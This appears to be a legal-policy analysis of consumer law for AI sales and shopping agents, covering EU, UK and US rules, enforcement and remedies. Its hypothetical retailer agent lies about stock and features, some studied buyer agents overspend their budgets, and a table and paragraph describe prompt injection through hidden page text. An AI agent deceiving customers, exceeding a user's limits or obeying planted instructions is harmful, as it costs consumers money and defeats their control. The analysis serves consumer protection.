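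Vendor liability could also be too large for small companies to bear. One faulty update might cause losses at all 300 retailers on the same day, and a vendor with few assets would go bankrupt before paying many of them. Compulsory insurance could help, but it would raise prices and might keep new vendors out. Ferguson similarly warned in Rytr's case that liability for other people's misuse could discourage useful tools. His warning is persuasive for a general model developer that doesn't know about the washing machine, but much less so for a vendor that trained an agent to increase sales, charged the retailer for the increase and never measured how often the agent made false claims to get it.

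## When the customer also uses an AI agent

Suppose the customer with the broken washing machine doesn't use the retailer's chat, but asks a buyer's agent to find a machine for a family of four, delivered by Saturday, for at most $900. The retailer's sales agent tells the buyer's agent that only two machines are left and that $850 is the lowest it can go. In fact, the warehouse holds forty, and the sales agent can go as low as $720. The buyer's agent accepts $850, and the customer gets a confirmation. Without the false statements, the buyer's agent would have kept bargaining and paid $780.

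The customer lost $70 because of two sentences that no human read. The legal tests for deception refer to misleading a consumer, and no court appears to have decided yet whether misleading a consumer's software is enough.

### Deception without a human reader

In many purchases through agents, the false statement will still reach the customer, so this problem will not arise. If the buyer's agent reports, "They have only two left, shall I take one?", the customer has read the retailer's claim. The problem is hardest when the agent buys without asking the customer.

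In that case the retailer could argue that it deceived nobody. The FTC's test refers to a consumer acting reasonably, and a consumer under the UCPD is a natural person. The customer never thought about the stock, so they had no false belief about it. English criminal law gives this argument some support. Lawyers had long doubted whether anyone can deceive a machine, so Parliament provided in the Fraud Act 2006 that a person can make a false representation to a device, with or without human intervention. The UK's consumer legislation appears to have no such provision, and the retailer could argue that Parliament would have included one if it had wanted the same result.

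The customer could answer that they made a decision and that the retailer distorted it through a delegate. If a customer sends a friend to buy a washing machine and the shop lies to the friend, the shop has misled the customer in any ordinary sense. The wording of Article 6 of the UCPD also helps, because a false statement, unlike a correct one, doesn't have to be likely to deceive the average consumer. It only has to be likely to change the consumer's decision, and this customer bought at $850 instead of $780.

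The retailer can't easily argue that the software, rather than the customer, made that mistaken decision. If the software's decisions are not the customer's, it is hard to see how the customer agreed to buy a washing machine at all. The argument for the customer therefore seems stronger in the EU, and probably in the UK, whose rules are similar.

The American test is harder to satisfy because the statement must be likely to mislead the consumer. The FTC could instead call the practice unfair, which requires injury but no false belief. In *Neovi*, the company was liable even though the people who lost money had often never dealt with the website that created the fraudulent cheques. The washing-machine retailer would argue that its customers could have avoided the loss by reviewing each purchase. But a customer who did so would have seen a suitable machine within budget and no sign that the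 price could have been $780.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

An American appeals court has ruled on the related question of who is acting when an AI agent acts. Amazon had obtained a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, Comet, but the Ninth Circuit set it aside around August 2026. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the law firm William Fry, the court held on the record before it that the user who directs the agent is the person who accesses Amazon's systems. The ruling applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers.

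Even if the user is the one visiting the shop, the ruling does not establish that a shop misleads the user when it misleads the agent. A court can decide who accessed a computer without deciding whose beliefs matter when a seller lies. The ruling also came at a preliminary stage, under a statute unrelated to selling.

Treating the agent's acts as the customer's can also hurt the customer. Suppose a customer sets a limit of $800 and their agent agrees to pay $900. The general rules on machine-made contracts would probably hold the customer to the deal, unless the seller knew or should have known about the mistake. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds little specific guidance in EU consumer law on how the customer, the agent's provider and the seller should share such a loss.

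### Bargaining between unequal agents

A sales agent may out-negotiate a buyer's agent without lying. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides had the retail price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost, which another AI model had estimated.

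The buyer also had a budget. The researchers tried five budgets for each product, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. For a washing machine that costs the retailer $700 and sells for $950, the budgets would range from $560 to $1,140. The researchers instructed both agents to reject any deal that broke their limits and stopped the bargaining after 30 rounds.

The choice of seller model mattered much more than the choice of buyer model. When GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, was the seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by 2.6 percentage points, or about $25 on a $950 machine. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points, or about $142 on the same machine. A better buying agent may therefore save the customer less than a better sales agent earns the retailer, at least with these models. Within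 one family of models, the larger versions got better deals in both roles.

Some agents also ignored their instructions. Buyers' agents exceeded their budgets or offered more than the retail price, and sales agents accepted less than the wholesale cost. Buyers' agents with large budgets tended to settle early, despite instructions to get the lowest price. Those with smaller budgets got significantly larger discounts on the same products. A customer who lets their agent spend $1,140 might therefore pay more than one who sets a limit of $825. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a customer with a free agent may still face a retailer that pays for a much better one.

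Consumer law does little about this inequality. A retailer may use a skilled negotiator, human or software, and a customer who gets a poor deal has no claim for that reason alone. The retailer risks liability only if its agent gets the better price by lying or by some other unfair practice.

A retailer may gain an advantage just by answering a customer's agent first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft, in which agents for customers and for invented Mexican restaurants and contractors could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. With ideal search, the best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

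This bias toward the first offer weakens the competition that normally protects customers. If the retailer offers a machine for $850 and a rival offers the same one for $800 three seconds later, the buyer's agent may already have accepted the $850 offer. Replying quickly is neither deceptive nor aggressive, so the provider of the buyer's agent is better placed to solve the problem, for example by making the agent wait for several offers.

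### Sentences that sway a buyer's agent

Sellers can also influence agents by adding a sentence to a product description. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They showed language models two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price and ratings and comparable specifications, and asked which one to recommend to a customer. One description had an extra sentence, such as "Only a few left in stock." The researchers then raised that product's price in steps until the model recommended it only half the time, and took the price difference at that point as the value of the sentence. They varied the order of the products because models tend to prefer the first one.

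The experiments consisted of 113,472 trials with seven models. Six of the changes in wording had similar effects when the prices were equal, each winning at least 95% of the choices, but they were worth from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. On a $950 washing machine, that is about $15 to $203.

This method could help an authority show that a false statement to a buyer's agent was material. If the retailer's agent falsely claims that only two machines are left, the authority could run the test with and without the claim and measure how much more the buyer's agent would pay. The authority would still have to prove that the claim was false, since a model that favours a product because 10,000 customers really bought it may be using relevant information sensibly.

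A preference for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" is harder to defend, since the two sentences state the same fact. But the difference in wording produced one of the largest price effects. An authority would struggle to call either sentence misleading, so a retailer could probably test many accurate sentences on popular buyers' agents and keep whichever led them to buy the most expensive machines.

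The experiment probably overstates how much such sentences matter in an ordinary purchase, because the two products were so closely matched. It also used older models, such as GPT-4o, and asked them for a recommendation without letting them search further. Other kinds of text can affect agents too. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites research in which shopping agents responded differently to "sponsored" labels and to endorsements by the platform. A label that many people ignore might therefore change what their agents buy.

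### The average consumer when software does the reading

If a court accepts that a seller can mislead a customer through the customer's AI agent, it still needs a test for what counts as misleading. It could ask how the average consumer would respond to reading the seller's messages or how the agents that people normally use would respond, and the two tests can give different results.

| What the retailer does | If the average consumer read it | If a typical buyer's agent read it |
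|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that two machines are left | Probably misleading | Misleading if such agents act on stock claims |
| Mentions a delivery charge only deep in its terms | Probably a misleading omission | Probably harmless, because the agent reads everything |
| Hides text on its page that tells AI agents to recommend its machine | Apparently harmless, because people would ignore it | Harmful if such agents obey it |

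The hidden text is an example of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system reads. Busch calls such tricks "agentic dark patterns" and also mentions images altered in ways that people can't see but that make an agent misidentify a product. A test based only on human readers would miss all of these tricks.

However, a test based only on software would let sellers bury important charges in long documents, which would hurt customers who read those documents themselves. An authority would also have to decide which agents are typical, and the answer could change every few months. Customers with a cheap or outdated agent might lose protection because better agents would have spotted the problem.

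A better test would be whether the practice was likely to change what an ordinary customer who uses an agent buys or pays. The law would still protect the person, and would treat the agent's weaknesses as part of that person's circumstances. Customers who shop through agents could also count as a targeted group, in which case the test would use the average member of that group. It is less clear whether customers with a weak agent could count as especially vulnerable, because having outdated software isn't infirmity, age or credulity.

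Even with a suitable benchmark, hidden instructions don't fit the rules on deception well. "Recommend this machine" is a command, so it can't be false. An EU authority could more naturally argue that hiding commands for customers' software is contrary to professional diligence. The FTC could argue that the practice is unfair if it causes enough harm.

The rules on pressure also need some adjustment. A false ten-minute deadline gives a person little time to look elsewhere, but an agent might compare forty shops in that time. Busch expects agents to be less susceptible than people to countdowns, nagging and emotional messages, but considers this benefit unproven. Buecheler and colleagues found that a simple claim of scarcity swayed the models they tested, which is a reason for caution.

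An agent can protect a customer by revealing less about them. A retailer that receives only the agent's messages can't see the customer's typing errors at eleven at night. Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, point out that this anonymity could also defeat parts of the legal test for vulnerable consumers. Losing that legal protection matters less when the seller can't detect and exploit the vulnerability. However, a bereaved customer's agent might still accept a bad offer that the seller makes to everyone.

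### Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would regulate buyers' agents directly. Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, including making contracts, without needing human intervention. Dolejš reports the law firm Bristows' view that this definition could include tools that follow fixed rules, because it does not depend on how the AI Act defines AI. A program that orders washing powder whenever the customer runs low could therefore qualify. Software would remain covered even if its user approved every purchase.

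Article 26 would apply to any trader that offers consumers such a system, whether it is an independent agent or a retailer's own shopping assistant. When customers first use the agent, they would have to choose one of three settings:

- They confirm every contract that the agent proposes.
- They confirm only contracts that meet criteria they have set, such as a maximum price.
- They confirm nothing, and the agent buys on its own.

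The provider would have to record the choice in a durable form, such as an email, and customers could change it at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to give the customer the main information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity. Customers would keep their consumer rights even if they let the agent buy without asking for confirmation.

Article 26(4)(b) would override the customer's setting if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation. For example, if a manufacturer paid the provider $60 whenever its agent proposed one of the manufacturer's washing machines, the agent would have to ask before buying one, even if the customer had told it to buy without asking. Legal 500 observes that an agent funded by subscriptions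 could act alone, while one funded by commissions would have to interrupt the customer for each purchase that involves a conflict of interest.

The rule gives providers a good reason to avoid commissions, but it may protect customers less when providers do take them, because people who receive many confirmation requests may approve them without much thought. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's experiment, "sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence on people's choices. A confirmation request is more prominent than a label, so it may work better, but that needs testing.

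The rule could also severely limit a retailer's own shopping assistant. The retailer stands to earn money from every washing machine the assistant proposes, so it always seems to have a conflict of interest. If so, the retailer could offer the no-confirmation setting but would almost never be able to use it. Legislators may want to clarify whether an obvious interest in selling one's own goods counts as a conflict of interest.

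Article 27 would reduce the seller's information duties when both sides use automated systems. This makes sense for information that mainly takes up screen space, but an agent still needs the facts that determine whether a purchase meets its instructions. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that had to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page gave the nightly rate and mentioned a mandatory charge included in it, but did not mention tax. Even after reading everything, the agent could not tell whether the stay fit the budget. A customer who sets a maximum price under Article 26 would face the same problem if the final text let sellers leave out part of the total.

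### What the proposal leaves open for sales agents

Articles 26 and 27 mainly concern the consumer's relationship with the company that provides the buyer's agent. Neither appears to specifically ban a seller from misleading that agent. A buyer's agent that earns no commissions can still pay $850 because the retailer's agent gave it a false stock figure.

Article 26 may not cover the seller's agent. A retailer's chat agent that only makes offers and takes orders acts for the retailer, so the retailer could argue that it isn't providing the customer with a system that buys for them. If the same agent also reorders washing powder on the customer's behalf, Article 26 would apply to that function. The article does not cover financial services, so its confirmation rules would not apply to an agent that arranges a loan for the customer.

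The proposed ban on manipulative interfaces in Article 10 could fill part of the gap, because a false message to a buyer's agent can distort what the customer buys even if no human reads the message. But two agents may exchange data directly, with no page or chat window. The retailer would then argue that there is no online interface. Even if that argument failed, an authority would still have to connect the message to the consumer's behaviour.

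The rules on misleading practices that the proposal carries over from the UCPD would remain available, but it would still be unclear who has to be misled. Legislators could remove this uncertainty by providing that a statement to a consumer's automated system counts as a statement to the consumer. They could model this on the Fraud Act's provision on devices.

### Whether agents need their own rules

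Busch makes the most developed case for specific legislation. Busch argues that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchase, usually by clicking through a screen. For example, the Consumer Rights Directive requires sellers to have customers explicitly acknowledge that they are agreeing to pay, typically by pressing a clearly labelled button. If the seller doesn't comply, the customer isn't bound by the contract. It is unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement, and two agents exchanging data may never encounter a button. A retailer that sells a $950 machine this way therefore risks being unable to hold the customer to the contract.

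Busch identifies three urgent gaps: the validity of contracts made through agents, the lack of protection for agents against manipulation, and the uncertainty about acknowledging payment. Busch recommends updating the official guidance on existing law and using the Digital Fairness Act to close the most serious gaps. More detailed rules could follow once the industry settles on technical standards, and some legal duties could then be written into those standards. A standard might require every offer to state the total price in a fixed field. That requirement would have solved the resort agent's problem, but it could not stop a seller from entering a false stock figure.

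Busch considers it riskier to wait than to write rules while agents' technology and business models are still changing, because the EU regulated online platforms only after they had become hard to change. But an early rule can lock in the wrong design. The incremental approach partly addresses this risk by leaving technical details until later. Busch's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in legal certainty for agents, though the views are Busch's own.

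In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' reactions to the European Commission's proposal, Busch welcomes the rules on agents. Busch expects them to keep consumers in control of automated purchases and to fill a gap in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The confirmation settings address much of the concern about control but do not appear to protect agents from manipulation by sellers.

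UK regulators have so far relied on existing law. On 9 March 2026, the CMA published a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, together with guidance for businesses. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026), the paper recognises benefits such as saving time and making better decisions, but warns that autonomy can increase risks such as dark patterns. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* (2026) reports that neither publication gives a fixed definition of agentic AI. The lack of a definition is less of a problem when the same law applies whatever the technology.

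Malloch and Rust say the CMA starts from the position that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision directly or delegates it to a bot. In the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, the CMA and the UK regulators for finance, data protection and communications explain how existing frameworks apply to personal AI agents.

A general ban on misleading customers remains relevant when the customer switches from a browser to an agent, and the CMA's starting point supports the view that customers keep their protection when they delegate a purchase. But it doesn't settle how to apply tests that legislators wrote for human decisions. Malloch and Rust question whether the "average consumer" and "transactional decision" tests will remain suitable when both sides use agents.

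Existing law can probably deal with the false stock claim, because a court can find that the retailer misled the customer through the customer's agent. Specific rules are more clearly needed for acknowledging payment, because the retailer and the customer both need to know before the purchase whether the agent's acceptance is enough.

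## Proving and punishing violations

Somebody has to prove that an AI agent made a false claim about stock, whether the claim misled a shopper or the shopper's software. False claims on an ordinary website are fairly easy to prove, because every visitor sees much the same page and an investigator can save a copy. In a coordinated check published in January 2023, European consumer authorities visited 399 online shops and found at least one of three types of dark pattern on 148 of them. An AI agent's claims are harder to prove because it can write a different reply for each customer in a private chat.

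### Why an agent's false statements are hard to find

When an agent wrongly tells a customer that a machine has a steam programme, the customer doesn't know that it gave the next customer the correct answer. Many customers never discover the mistake. Those who do will mostly complain to the retailer, so an authority may hear from only a handful over several months.

Investigators can't reliably establish what an agent told a customer by asking it the same question again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can answer correctly once and wrongly minutes later. The software around the model also supplies different customer data each time, and the vendor may have replaced the model since the complaint. Even if the agent answers an investigator correctly 19 times out of 20, it may still have given the customer a false answer.

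An agent may also treat investigators differently from real customers. If it adapts its offers to purchase history, it has little data on an investigator's day-old account. Sometimes a company deliberately treats investigators differently. In 2017 *The New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to show a fake version of its app to officials who were trying to catch its drivers.

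### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose the agent has 2 million conversations a year and misstates something in 0.5% of them, which makes 10,000 conversations with a misstatement. An authority that doesn't know this runs 200 test conversations. If each one independently has a 0.5% chance of containing a misstatement, the chance of finding none is

(1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The authority therefore has a 37% chance of finding no misstatements and a 37% chance of finding exactly one, which the retailer could dismiss as a fluke. Finding none doesn't clear the retailer, because even if the true rate were 1.5%, or 30,000 conversations a year, about one test in twenty would find none.

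The authority would need about 600 test conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one misstatement, and many more to estimate the rate. In 10,000 conversations it would expect to find 50, but could easily find anywhere from 36 to 64 by chance. Software can hold that many conversations quickly, though people would have to check the results against the product data.

A few good complaints can save an authority thousands of random tests by showing it where to look. Suppose all 10,000 misstatements occur in the 50,000 conversations where customers ask whether a machine is in stock. The error rate in those conversations is 20%, so 20 test questions about stock have a 99% chance of finding at least one false answer.

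These figures assume that the tests are independent. Sending the same question to the same version of the agent 200 times gives a good estimate of how it handles that question, but very little information about its other conversations.

### When errors become a practice

Section 5 covers "acts" as well as practices, so its wording doesn't support the retailer if it argues that 99.5% of its agent's conversations were accurate and that the others contained accidents, not a "practice". But the FTC may bring a case only if it would be in the public interest. In *FTC v. Klesner* (1929), the Supreme Court dismissed a case that it considered a private quarrel between two Washington window-shade sellers. A case about one customer's wrong answer about steam might fail for the same reason, but a case about 10,000 wrong answers should easily meet the public-interest requirement.

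It is less certain whether the FTC could treat 10,000 unrelated errors as one violation. DiResta notes that the agency's proposed statement on AI accuracy doesn't treat incorrect outputs as violations in themselves. The statement isn't aimed at shops, but it suggests the current FTC would want more than an error rate to find a violation.

A pattern in the agent's errors would help the FTC's case. The agent might have invented the same steam programme for 3,000 people, or 900 of every 1,000 errors might have made a product look better than it was. Errors unrelated to selling should put some customers off, so if the errors strongly favour sales, that suggests training or testing produced them. The FTC would also have a better case if the retailer had seen the errors in its own records and left the agent running.

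In the EU, a single false answer to a customer can break consumer protection law. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a customer asked a Hungarian cable company when his contract ended, and an employee gave him the wrong date. As a result, he paid two providers for the same period, which cost him less than €20. The Court of Justice held that this was a misleading commercial practice even though the error was unintentional and affected only one customer. It also didn't matter to the court that he could have found the right date himself. The number of false answers matters mainly when an authority decides whether to bring a case and how large a fine to impose.

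In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose fines only for practices that harm the collective interests of consumers, so a customer with an isolated problem normally has to pursue it alone.

### Who has to keep the conversations

If the retailer has kept the chats, it can search all 2 million rather than sample them. Besides the text, a useful log includes the model version, the standing instructions, the product and customer data that the software supplied, the agent's price limit, and which version of a sales test the customer was in.

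No general law in the United States, the EU or the UK appears to require shops to keep such logs. Some narrower rules come close:

- Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply or use high-risk systems must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. A shop's sales agent is normally not high-risk, and the amendments of July 2026 postponed the duty anyway.
- The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule requires sellers to keep certain records for five years, including scripts, prerecorded messages and details of calls. It doesn't clearly cover a conversation that software composes as it goes, and it doesn't apply to chats on a website.
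- Once a company can reasonably expect an American lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence. This doesn't help if the company deleted the chats before anyone complained.

The CMA's guidance implies that businesses should keep records of some of their agents' exchanges with customers. Lewis Silkin reports that it tells businesses to review these exchanges regularly when the agents handle refund requests, which they can't do without records. The guidance doesn't appear to set a minimum period for keeping them.

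Zweifel-Keegan goes further, arguing that Ferguson's remark about audit trails creates a "de facto federal standard" under which companies will need logs that nobody can alter. That overstates the effect of one remark at a public event. A retailer doesn't violate Section 5 just by deleting old chats, but deleting them may make it harder to defend itself. If a customer produces a screenshot of the steam claim, a retailer with no record of the conversation can only suggest that the screenshot is fake.

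Two million chats would fit on an ordinary hard drive, so storing the text costs little. The main reason to delete it is privacy. The GDPR doesn't allow companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, and customers may mention illnesses or debts in a chat. But the GDPR lets companies keep what they need for legal claims, so a European retailer could probably justify storing sales conversations for the two years of the legal guarantee, with sensitive details removed where possible. If a rule set a fixed period, each retailer wouldn't have to decide how long is justified.

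### Other ways to get evidence

The EU's current rules on cooperation between consumer authorities let each authority make test purchases, under a cover identity where necessary. A single test purchase reveals one offer, but a coordinated group of testers can compare offers made at the same moment, as the volunteers who exposed Instacart's price tests did. To test a sales agent, they would also have to vary what they say, because a customer who mentions a broken machine may get a different reply from one who is browsing.

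The FTC can also demand documents and testimony before it sues anyone. It has started to use such powers on companies that develop AI, though not over sales. Benesch's *One Year In, FTC’s “Operation AI Comply” Continues Under New Administration* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots that children use as companions and sent questions to companies including Alphabet, Meta, Snap and OpenAI. A year later it began investigating leading AI developers. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the FTC planned to question their executives.

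Demands of this kind can reveal a retailer's instructions and test results, which no customer could get by chatting with the agent. They can also take a long time to resolve. When the FTC sent demands to several medical associations in January 2026, the associations asked the agency to withdraw them. The FTC refused in March, and the dispute was still in court in April, according to the *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to a Senate committee.

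Sellers need a basis for their factual claims, so the FTC can ask the retailer for its evidence about steam programmes or noise levels instead of testing the machines. This doesn't help prove that the agent made the claims or that it timed a warranty offer for when the customer was tired.

Authorities also have their own AI systems. Poland's consumer authority uses ARBUZ to find unfair clauses in standard contracts, and the European Commission runs an online laboratory, the EU eLab, that national authorities can use for investigations. Similar software could pose as thousands of customers or read a retailer's logs, but people would need to check its results. Suppose 10,000 of a retailer's 2 million conversations contain a misstatement, and a program catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 conversations correctly and 19,900 wrongly, so only 31% of its flags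 would be correct. An authority could still use the program to narrow the search, then have people read a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations. They would find about 310 with misstatements, which is much better evidence than 200 blind tests are likely to produce.

### The FTC's AI cases since 2024

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases about deceptive uses of AI. Lina Khan, then its chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". The next administration rejected some of Khan's legal theories but has continued to bring cases over false claims about AI. In May 2026 DLA Piper counted 13 such cases since 2024, and found that seven of the latest eight concerned marketing to other businesses.

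The table sorts the main cases by what the FTC objected to.

| What was wrong | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of income from AI-run businesses | Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine, Click Profit, Growth Cave, Air AI | Bans on selling business opportunities, often with large judgments |
| Exaggerated or unsupported claims about what an AI product could do | DoNotPay, Workado, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe | Limits on future claims, and in some cases payments |
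| Advertising based on an AI tool that did not exist | Cox Media Group and two suppliers | Payments of $930,000 in total |
| A writing tool that could produce fake reviews | Rytr | A ban, which the FTC later set aside |

Most of the money involved came from people who wanted to start online shops. The FTC alleged that Ascend Ecom took at least $25 million from customers by promising them five-figure monthly incomes, and pressured unhappy customers to delete bad reviews. Click Profit advertised "an automated, AI-powered system", but according to Benesch, a fifth of its customers earned nothing after hosting fees and another third earned less than $2,500. The Growth Cave case ended in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026). Mondaq's *FTC Updates* (2026) reports that the remaining defendants accepted a ban on selling business opportunities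 and credit repair programmes.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It claimed that customers could use its chatbot to "sue for assault without a lawyer" and create valid legal documents. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had employed no lawyers and had not tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace a professional.

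Workado sold a program for detecting text written by AI and advertised it as 98% accurate. Benesch reports that the FTC put the true figure at 53%, which is little better than guessing. Workado claimed to have trained the underlying model on a wide range of sources, including blogs and Wikipedia, but the model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively. The company paid nothing, but it must tell its customers about the order and have reliable evidence for any future claims about accuracy.

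The problem isn't limited to small start-ups selling subscriptions. FTC records also describe cases involving Evolv, which made security scanners, and IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software that it advertised as free of racial and gender bias.

None of these cases was about what a seller's AI agent told a shopper, though a few come close. In the FBA Machine case, the company's "sales agents" told buyers that the business was "risk-free" and falsely guaranteed refunds, but nothing in the FTC's account suggests that they were software. DoNotPay had a chatbot, but the FTC objected to how the company advertised it, not to a particular answer it gave. Air AI's agent made up answers, which the FTC used as evidence that the product didn't work. Rite Aid used AI on its own customers, but that case, from 2023, concerned facial recognition.

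This covers only the cases that the FTC presents as AI cases. The agency also brings many subscription cases, such as those against Uber and JustAnswer, and one of them could involve an automated chat without anyone calling it an AI case. In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, but it concerned risks to young users.

The lack of FTC cases about what sales agents tell customers is weak evidence that the agents behave well. Workado published its accuracy figure, and anyone with a few hundred texts of known origin could test it. DoNotPay's slogans were on its website. Outsiders can't check a retailer's private conversations with customers as easily, so the FTC would probably have found more cases about advertising even if sales agents had misled just as many people.

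### State, European and British cases

State authorities have a similar record. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI program that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the state alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. To support such a claim by testing alone, the company would have needed to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors, far more than most companies check by hand.

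Massachusetts took a broader view of what a company owes its customers when it uses AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the state alleged that it had failed to test its lending models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and immigrant applicants. Utah's lawsuit against Snap, filed in June 2025, is partly about what the company's chatbot, My AI, told teenagers, though My AI was not acting as a sales agent.

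The German judgment against Aesthetify is much closer to the retailer's situation, because it concerned a chatbot's answers to a potential customer. The court ordered the company to stop without needing an estimate of how many people had read the answers. Italy's competition authority investigated whether the AI developer DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent information. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

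The CMA opened its first eight investigations under its new powers in November 2025. They included one into whether Wayfair's time-limited sales ended on time, and others into whether two appliance retailers had signed customers up for optional extras by default. An AI sales agent could use the same tactics, but the CMA was investigating ordinary web pages. It does not appear to have announced a case about an AI agent.

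### What a seller can lose

Suppose the washing-machine retailer has worldwide sales of $450 million a year, a third of them in the EU. Its agent misled 10,000 customers, of whom 5,000 bought something and lost an average of $60, or $300,000 in total. A thousand of the 10,000 live in California. If each authority were dealing with the whole problem, the highest penalties would be roughly as follows.

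| Authority | Maximum penalty | For this retailer |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, in a first case under Section 5 alone | None | $0 |
| California | $2,500 for each violation | $2.5 million |
| CMA | 10% of worldwide turnover | $45 million |
| EU national authorities, in coordinated cases | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | $6 million or more |
| European Commission, under the proposed Digital Fairness Act | 6% of worldwide turnover | $27 million |

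These are maximum fines, and no authority is likely to fine a retailer $45 million over $300,000 of accidental harm. The differences still affect how much a retailer should spend on testing. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an existing order, so a retailer that repeats a mistake after such an order risks much larger penalties than it did the first time.

The 6% fine would come from Article 35(6) of the proposed Digital Fairness Act. Under Article 30(4), the European Commission could investigate and punish "widespread infringements with a Union dimension" itself, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The current cooperation rules use that term for practices that affect at least two-thirds of the member states, which together must have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If legislators keep that definition, a retailer that sells only in Ireland and France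 would still deal with national authorities. For coordinated cases, Article 35(3) and (4) would keep the existing rule that the maximum national fine must be at least 4% of turnover, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown.

The Commission currently helps national authorities coordinate but can't enforce these rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The proposal would require companies from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative there, which would make it harder for a distant seller to ignore an investigation.

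Central enforcement would suit cases involving AI sales agents because it could bring scattered evidence together. If twenty national authorities each received three complaints about the same false stock claim, they might all treat them as a few isolated errors. A single authority that received all 60 would probably ask the retailer for its logs.

### Getting the money back to customers

For about forty years the FTC obtained most of its refunds for victims of fraud under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section doesn't authorise the FTC to obtain money. The agency has asked Congress to restore the power, most recently in testimony in April 2026, but Congress does not appear to have done so.

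To recover customers' money from a company that has violated only Section 5 and refuses to settle, the FTC now has to win an administrative case, obtain a final order and then sue again in federal court. There it must prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is a serious problem when software makes the false statement. The FTC can stop a retailer's agent from inventing steam programmes without proving that anyone knew about it, but it may not be able to get the customers' $300,000 back. Logs showing that the retailer had noticed the errors and carried on could allow the FTC to recover the money.

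The FTC has several ways around this. It can rely on statutes and rules that carry their own penalties, as it did against Amazon over Prime subscriptions. It can settle, as it did with Cox. Or it can sue together with a state whose law still allows refunds. In April 2026 the FTC and Maryland settled with Lindsay Automotive Group, a car dealer they accused of advertising low prices and then charging most buyers more. Maryland will administer the refunds, and more than $75 million in charges may qualify. None of these routes helps much if the company has no money, as in the Air AI case.

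Customers can also sue retailers under most state consumer laws, but a $60 loss rarely justifies a lawsuit unless thousands of people sue together in a class action. Many American companies prevent this with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator and bans class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that they had paid $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against such clauses, so the couple couldn't bring a class action.

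An arbitration clause has to be part of the contract, so a retailer that takes orders inside a chat needs to show it to customers there. Some lawyers have used these clauses against companies by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, because the company often has to pay most of the fees. If the retailer's fee were $1,500 a case, 5,000 claims would cost it $7.5 million before any were decided. Arbitration clauses don't bind the FTC or state attorneys general, because they never agreed to them.

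Arbitration clauses are much less useful to European and British retailers. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms lists many of them as potentially unfair, and in the UK they are automatically unfair for consumer claims of up to £5,000. EU law also requires member states to let approved consumer organisations sue for compensation on behalf of a group. The UK allows opt-out group claims in competition cases but not generally in consumer law. A British customer who has lost $60 may therefore still depend on the CMA, which can fine a business and order it to compensate customers.
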